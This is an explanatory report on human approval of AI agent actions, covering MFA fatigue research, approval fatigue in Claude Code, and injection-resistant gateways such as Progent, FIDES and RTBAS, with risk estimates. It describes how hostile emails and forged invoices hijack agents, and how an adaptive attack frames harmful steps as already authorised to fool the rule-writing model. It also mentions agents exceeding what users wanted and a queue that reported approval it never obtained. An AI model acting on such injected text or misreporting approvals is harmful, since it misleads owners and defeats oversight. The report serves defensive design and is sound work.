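Many companies protect accounts with a prompt on the employee's phone, which asks them to approve or deny a login after someone enters the right password. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how an attacker with a stolen password can trigger hundreds of prompts in a short time, until the user accepts one by mistake or to stop the prompts.

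Microsoft found that about 1% of users accept a simple prompt on the first try (Weinert, 2022, *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*). If every prompt had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, an attacker who sent 100 would succeed about 63% of the time. Real prompts are not independent, because a user may become suspicious after the first few or lose patience later.

Users are much easier to fool when they expect a prompt. In *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications* (2021), Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues had participants log in to an account, and a simulated attacker logged in to the same account moments later. The participant's phone received two similar prompts, and nothing linked either one to the participant's own browser. Participants approved the attacker's prompt about 68% of the time, and about 99%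 of the time when it also showed their own location.

An agent's owner usually isn't surprised by a request for approval, because the agent is working on a task the owner gave it. Microsoft's 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often owners would approve a harmful action. The 68% figure is probably closer, although it comes from a small laboratory study of logins.

With *number matching*, the login screen shows a two-digit number that the user has to type into the phone. If an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen. A user who just wants the prompts to stop can't approve one by tapping, and would have to guess the number or get it from the attacker. According to Weinert, number matching "eliminated" these attacks in live customer environments when Microsoft combined it with details of the login's location and app. Weinert gives no before-and-after figures,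 and Microsoft sells the product, but the mechanism makes a large improvement plausible.

Showing users a code works less well than requiring them to type it. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025), 65 people each logged in 24 times. The login screen and the phone both displayed a code of four or six characters, and participants were supposed to approve the login only if the codes matched. The codes differed in half of the logins.

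Participants approved 97% of the genuine logins and 49.6% of the attacks. Six-character codes were no better than four-character ones, and participants took about eight seconds on average for both genuine logins and attacks. They seem to have compared the codes about half the time and otherwise approved. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu describe the result as close to chance, but people who were guessing would also have rejected half of the genuine logins. In a questionnaire afterwards, 72% said they always or often checked the code.

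The mismatched codes were clearly different. In one example, the screen displayed L1BO and the phone displayed JX0E, so anyone who looked at both would have noticed. The 50% acceptance rate is lower than the 68% for prompts without a code, but the experiments had different designs, so the actual improvement may be larger or smaller.

A confirmation step can require more than a tap without annoying people. In a design called REPLICATE, the user approves a login by reproducing something shown in the browser, such as by moving a key in a particular direction. According to *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in "Just Tap" Push-based Authentication*, participants found several versions competitive with tapping and fairly clearly preferred them to entering a PIN.

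People sometimes fail at even a simple tap. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of a widely used login app, found that users failed to complete 4.35% of the app's prompts. At that rate, an owner who received 50 requests a day would fail to complete about two of them, and the gateway would have to treat those as refusals.

Number matching would protect agents less than it protects logins. It protects logins because the attacker and the user are looking at different screens, but a hijacked agent makes its request from the owner's session. The gateway would show the owner the number whether the invoice was genuine or forged, and the owner could copy it either way. The number could still prevent mix-ups between two requests open at the same time.

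Copying also draws a person's attention only to what they copy. Participants in the bank experiment had to copy a code from each text message, and many did so without noticing that the same message showed the wrong account number. A gateway could instead ask the owner to type the last four digits of the supplier's account from the firm's paper records. If the agent was about to pay a different account, the digits would almost certainly differ, and the gateway would refuse the payment even if the owner noticed nothing wrong. The check would not protect an owner who copied the digits from the forged invoice.

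### How people answer their agents

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than banks do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. It also describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 97%.

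A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to give them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic tested how reliably people check permission prompts by having 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

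Testers did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so part of the drop could have another cause. For example, testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

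The testers had less at stake than an owner whose files or money were at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in an unfamiliar environment. Both would make them less careful than a typical user. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, since the company was replacing manual approval as the default. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

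The replacement, auto mode, uses a second model to decide which actions to block. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. It missed only six of the 143 that people refused, so also requiring approval from people who checked this carelessly would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

A careful reviewer might add much more protection. In its earlier account, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In some of those cases an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some of Claude's mistakes when it works for them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

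Its data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

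### Switching approvals off

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that automatically approves some commands. Most of these rules approve any command that starts a program such as Python, which removes the check from almost every action.

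People approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically about 20% of the time, while users with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Manual approval was the default, according to Anthropic's text, reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so part of the rise may reflect people changing the settings to suit a preference they already had.

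Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent work alone for longer but stepping in when something seemed unusual. This can be a sensible way to supervise coding, because users can often undo a bad edit.

Relying on the owner to notice a problem is a poor way to supervise payments. The bank may have sent the money before the owner notices anything. A hijacked agent may also look normal because it still completes the real task, as GPT-5 usually did in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

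### Judging an action instead of matching a code

The task in pairing experiments has a clear right answer, because two codes either match or they don't, and the person can see both. An owner reviewing a $1,900 payment to a paper supplier has to decide whether the firm ordered the paper, whether someone has already paid the bill and whether the account belongs to the supplier, and the screen may show none of this. Even a perfectly attentive owner can approve a forged invoice, so a low error rate for comparing codes is weak evidence of how well owners judge payments.

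Anthropic's experiment is closer to an agent's daily use, but its commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, so it mainly measured whether people read the prompt. Neither it nor the pairing studies measured how often owners who read the prompt recognise a plausible fraud. Owners might do better than the testers because they know their suppliers and are spending their own money, or worse because a forged invoice looks normal.

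Attacks were also far more common in the experiments than they would be for most owners. In Jubur, Saxena and Reegu's study, half of the logins were attacks. In the fingerprint study, a fifth of the comparisons were, excluding the completely different pairs. The fingerprint researchers acknowledged that a realistic test would contain very few attacks, but they needed enough to calculate an error rate. An owner might approve thousands of genuine requests before seeing a harmful one, and by then may have stopped expecting any. Each experiment also took place in a single session, so the results can't show whether people get worse at checking over months, or whether nearly approving a harmful request makes them careful again.

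People seem to engage more with some decisions than with others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must come from the difference between the questions, since a user may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach. But the gap also suggests that people will push back when a request describes something they have an opinion about.

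A firm can estimate its own *s* with a version of Anthropic's method. Once a week, the gateway could show the owner a made-up request that should be refused, such as a payment to an unknown account, and record the answer without carrying it out. If the owner approved five of the 52 requests in a year, the estimate would be about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 21%. The tests might also make the owner more alert, in which case the estimate would stay valid only if the firm continued them.

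## Deciding which actions to confirm and estimating the remaining risk

People approve most of what their agents ask for, often without checking, so a gateway should ask only when it has to. It can refuse many tool calls, or run them under a rule, without asking. A designer should first decide what the agent may never do, then what it may do by rule, and have the owner confirm only the rest.

The small firm never has a reason to let its agent add an approver or delete the backups, so the gateway can forbid both. It can allow the agent to read and archive mail, and to pay suppliers already in the firm's records up to a limit. The owner then has to consider only cases such as a first payment to a new supplier.

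### Criteria for asking

Confirmation is more important for actions that can't be undone. A firm can restore an archived email, for example, but can't recall one it has sent. Designers should test whether an action is reversible, since a backup that nobody has restored may not work. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes ways to measure whether agents act with authority, including the share of reversible actions that a system can undo within a stated time.

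The value at stake also affects which actions to confirm. A limit on single payments needs a limit on the daily total as well, because a hijacked agent could otherwise split a large payment into small ones.

A new recipient is a reason to ask for confirmation because nobody has checked that recipient yet. A payment to an account the firm has used for years relies on an earlier check, as with trusted beneficiaries in EU payment rules.

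The last criterion is whether untrusted text influenced the action. An attacker may have chosen an account number that came from an email, but asking the owner to confirm a number they typed into the paired phone adds little. A gateway can apply this criterion only if it tracks where each value came from, and many gateways receive just the finished call.

### Progent's rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gateway of that simpler kind. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. It can respond to a blocked call by ending the run, asking the owner, or returning an error so that the agent tries something else. By default in the paper, it returns the error, so most blocked calls never reach the owner.

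Because writing rules by hand for every task would be tedious, a language model writes them from the owner's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose the owner asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's to-do email. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The instructions are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the owner's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting. Once the agent has looked up the owner's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

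A hostile email could influence these proposals. Progent therefore checks them with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions cannot grow unnoticed. In Shi and colleagues' tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

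Approving rules takes the owner little effort, but each approval covers every call the rule allows. An owner who agrees that the agent may send money to any recipient has also agreed to every later payment. The confirmation request should therefore show the exact terms of the new rule.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, although the experimenters automatically approved every change that loosened the rules. The initial rules alone cut it to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed an ideal reviewer who would never grant unrestricted access to a tool such as sending money and would reject any malicious recipient.

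Accurate rules are harder to write for an agent with many tools. AgentDojo offers about 20 tools per task, and the AgentDyn benchmark about 33. Li and colleagues, who created AgentDyn, found that Progent's usefulness dropped sharply on it for this reason. Progent also cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that persuades the agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

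### FIDES and RTBAS, which label data by origin

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, tracks where values come from (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). Much like CaMeL, it labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people entitled to read all the sources may read it.

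The gateway then allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it came from trusted data, and lets information leave only if every recipient is entitled to read it. A designer can also set rules for single arguments, such as requiring a message's recipient to be trusted while allowing its text to come from a web search. If the firm required a trusted recipient for payments, the account number on the forged invoice would fail the check.

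Under FIDES, an agent that reads an untrusted email can no longer make consequential tool calls. FIDES therefore hides such text in variables, which the agent can pass to a tool without reading. As in CaMeL, a separate model without tools can read the hidden text, for example to check whether it contains a meeting request. A designer may decide that a yes-or-no answer carries too little information to hijack the agent.

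The 2025 version of FIDES blocks any call that breaks its rules, without asking the user. With GPT-4o, it completed 52.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an agent without rules. Many of those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the resulting payment, and the user has no chance to confirm that the file was genuine.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that pauses any call that breaks its rules on untrusted or private data until the user confirms it. In one example, a user asks an agent to look up a recipe for Lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from a website, so only the user can decide whether to accept it.

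Asking the owner to confirm whenever the conversation contains untrusted text would produce constant requests, so RTBAS estimates which parts the next step depends on. It does this with either a second language model or a small network trained on attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. It then hides any text with more restrictive labels than the parts the step depends on. If the estimate wrongly leaves out an untrusted email, the agent can't see it, so the task may fail but the email can't influence a tool call. If the estimate includes too much, the owner gets unnecessary requests.

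On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its rules and lost less than 2% of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues assume that developers supply correct labels, which they call an open problem. Narisetty and colleagues note that in the deployed form of FIDES, data with a forgotten label counts as trusted.

RTBAS asks the user when untrusted data would drive an action, while the original FIDES refuses the action. Progent asks when a task needs wider permissions, regardless of where the data came from.

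### Endorsing data or approving calls

A later Microsoft system, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), extends FIDES with questions to the user and tries to ask as few as possible. It tells the agent about the labels and rules so that the agent can look for a plan that breaks no rules. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, endorsing it once replaces ten separate approvals.

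The table gives their results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. The requests are totals over all the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Requests to the user | Tasks completed with no request |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels data and asks only when a call breaks the rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, with requests added | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, the new system | about 17 | 59.1% |

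With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 requests to FIDES's 36.8 but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%.

Kolluri and colleagues counted requests when nobody was attacking, and they assumed that a person would catch every harmful one. People may catch more harmful requests when they see fewer requests overall, but with endorsement, more depends on each answer. If an email lists ten jobs and an attacker added one of them, an owner who endorses the email authorizes all ten. Endorsing a forged invoice turns its account number into trusted data. Endorsement suits a colleague's list of reversible jobs, but payments need approval of the exact call.

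Labels also don't protect against honest mistakes. An agent can misread a trusted instruction and pay ten times the right amount, so an owner may still want to confirm large payments that involve no untrusted data.

### OpenAI's approach to transfers of information

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to information leaving ChatGPT. An attacker needs a *source* (a way to influence the agent) and a *sink* (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). For example, a web page can be a source, and opening a link can be a sink because the address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

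Safe Url blocks such a transfer or shows it to the user. It also covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches in Deep Research. According to OpenAI, it rarely has to act because the model refuses most known attacks. When it blocks a transfer, it tells the agent to find another way to do the task, so the user doesn't have to answer a question.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so software caps the refunds and flags suspicious messages. The cap limits losses even when the worker believes a lie. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often Safe Url prompts users for confirmation, how often it fails to detect a transfer, or how often users approve a harmful one.

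### The test of Progent on a small model

Most results for these gateways come from tests by their designers, which use fixed attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an outside test of Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They combined the first eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo with every attack and ran the test three times.

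An adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the rules. The planted text described the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorized, to get the model to add it to the permitted calls.

| Part of AgentDojo | Attack success without Progent | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
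| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

The protection was considerable, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and the system made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The workspace results can't be used to measure Progent's protection, because no attack succeeded there even without it. The small model answered the user's question and ignored the planted instructions. Across the remaining results, the mean attack success rate is about 38.7% without Progent, 6.4% with it and 4.0% under the adaptive attack.

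An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the text sound harmless to the rule-writing model also made it less compelling to the agent. Shi and colleagues had also found that three adaptive attacks, one of them automated, barely raised attack success. Neither test included attacks designed to use only calls that the rules already allow. Narisetty and colleagues also did not try an automated search like the ones that broke most of the twelve earlier defenses. A stronger agent might carry out complicated attacks that the small model could not. The test is therefore mild evidence that Progent is hard to trick, and its rates are a poor basis for estimating those of a current commercial agent.

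### Measuring how often a system asks

Narisetty and colleagues also propose measuring the endorsement-request rate, which is how often a defense asks the user to endorse an action. They see it as a measure of both inconvenience and exposure, since an attacker can try to mislead the user at every request. The rate would also show whether a low attack rate came from good rules or from passing the hard decisions to a person, but their results do not include it.

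The rate alone doesn't show whether the system asks about the right actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* separates two measures:

- **Escalation recall:** of the cases that needed a question, the share in which the system asked before acting.
- **Escalation precision:** of the questions asked, the share in which the review changed the outcome or the action really required approval.

Suppose that 20 of 200 test actions need the owner's approval. If a gateway asks the owner to confirm 60 actions, including 18 of those 20, its recall is 90% and its precision is 30%. A gateway that asked about all 200 would have 100% recall but only 10% precision, and its owner would probably soon stop reading the requests.

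Estimating the remaining risk also requires measuring how reviewers respond to confirmation requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and testing reviewers with wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect.

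### Estimating the combined risk

Suppose an email has already misled the agent, which now attempts a harmful action. Let *s* be the share of such actions that pass silently, and *h* the share of the others that a person wrongly approves. One attempt succeeds with probability:

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*h*

This *q* starts from a misled agent, unlike the earlier *q*, which was the chance of misleading it. If *n* attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability:

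1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Weng's prototype silently passed 10% of a catalogue of abusive commands, which gives a value for *s*. An *h* of 5% is only an illustration, and an optimistic one, since testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

| Silent passes (*s*) | Wrong approvals (*h*) | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
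| 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 79% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 65% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 86% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a 20-bit code on each attempt, so the 14.5% risk is roughly 150,000 times larger. Even a perfect reviewer would leave a 10% risk, because the reviewer never sees actions that pass without a confirmation request.

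Reducing *s* by one percentage point has a similar effect to reducing *h* by one point in the first row, but lowering *s* can raise *h*. Suppose a stricter gateway halves silent passes to 5% by asking many more questions. If the extra questions push wrong approvals above 10%, the owner is worse off than before.

Forbidding actions avoids this trade-off. If the gateway blocks a share *b* of harmful actions outright, the formula becomes:

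*q* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *b*)*h*

Firm rules reduce risk most for owners who check requests least carefully. With *s* at 10% and *b* at 60%, the risk per attempt falls from 87% to about 36% for an owner who wrongly approves 86% of requests, but only from 14.5% to 11.5% for the careful owner with an *h* of 5%.

The owner's risk per hostile email is lower, since most of these emails fail to mislead the agent. If 2.87% mislead it, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Sol, about 0.4% would lead to a harmful action. An attacker who sent a hundred would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. These estimates are only rough because they multiply results from unrelated tests.

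The weakest assumption is that repeated attempts are independent. A gateway's rules give the same result every time, so repeating a command that they catch never produces a silent pass. With *s* at 10% and *h* at 5%, an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen command ten times succeeds about 46% of the time, rather than the 79% that independence would imply. An attacker who knows the rules can choose a command that passes silently and succeed on the first attempt. The 10% doesn't limit such an attacker because it is an average over a catalogue of commands.

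The owner's answers also affect each other. If the owner refuses one harmful request, then stops the agent and investigates, the attacker gets only one attempt and the risk stays at 14.5%. If the owner clicks "no" and carries on, later requests may arrive when the owner is tired or in a hurry.

Attempts to mislead a model are not independent either. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 that Narisetty and colleagues quote, assuming independence gave an estimate that was close for ten attempts but far too pessimistic for a hundred.

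A firm should estimate *s* separately for each tool. Weng's 10% came from shell commands, which can do almost anything. A payment tool with only two fields should have far fewer silent passes if its gateway requires confirmation for every new account.

Small tests can't establish that the silent-pass rate *s* is low. Weng's prototype let none of the author's own 22 attacks through silently, but the true rate could still be as high as about 13%. Showing with 95% confidence that *s* is below 1% takes about 300 harmful test actions with no silent passes, and those actions have to resemble what an attacker would choose.

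### Requirements to check before relying on a channel

These estimates assume that the gateway is running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an approval queue that its author built to hold decisions an agent was not allowed to make. When a required component was missing, some of the scripts let actions through, and the system could still report that approval existed. An owner should therefore test each requirement on the installed system with harmless actions.

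| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Every consequential call goes through the gateway, and the agent has no credentials that work without it. | List all the agent's tools, including built-in ones, and try each with the gateway switched off. |
| If any component is missing or any answer is late, the action does not run. | Switch off each component in turn, including the phone. |
| Only the owner can answer, and only through the chosen channel. | From the agent's account, try to open the prompt, the owner's messages and the list of approvers. |
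| The request shows every detail that matters, taken from the call itself, and says when the gateway cannot inspect something. | Compare the screen with the stored call for each tool. |
| An approval covers one exact call and the files that the call depends on. | After approving, change an argument and then a script, and confirm that the gateway refuses both. |
| Each approval works once, for one numbered request, and expires. | Send the same answer twice, then send one after the time limit. |
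| Any short code comes from a protocol with a commitment and is long enough for a year's use. | Calculate the yearly risk, and confirm that repeated failures suspend approvals. |
| The owner can compare a new recipient with evidence that the agent did not supply. | Trace where the account details on the screen came from. |
| The agent's permissions grow only with the owner's approval, and data without a label counts as untrusted. | Ask the agent to widen a rule, and give the gateway an unlabelled file. |
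| The rate of silent passes is known for each tool. | Use harmful test actions written by someone who did not design the gateway. |
| The rate of wrong approvals is known, and the number of daily requests has a limit. | Include made-up requests that the owner should refuse, and record the answers. |
| A refusal pauses the task until the owner has investigated. | Refuse a request, and confirm that the agent cannot submit a reworded version. |
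| Replacing a lost phone requires evidence as strong as the first pairing did. | Go through the replacement procedure before anyone needs it. |
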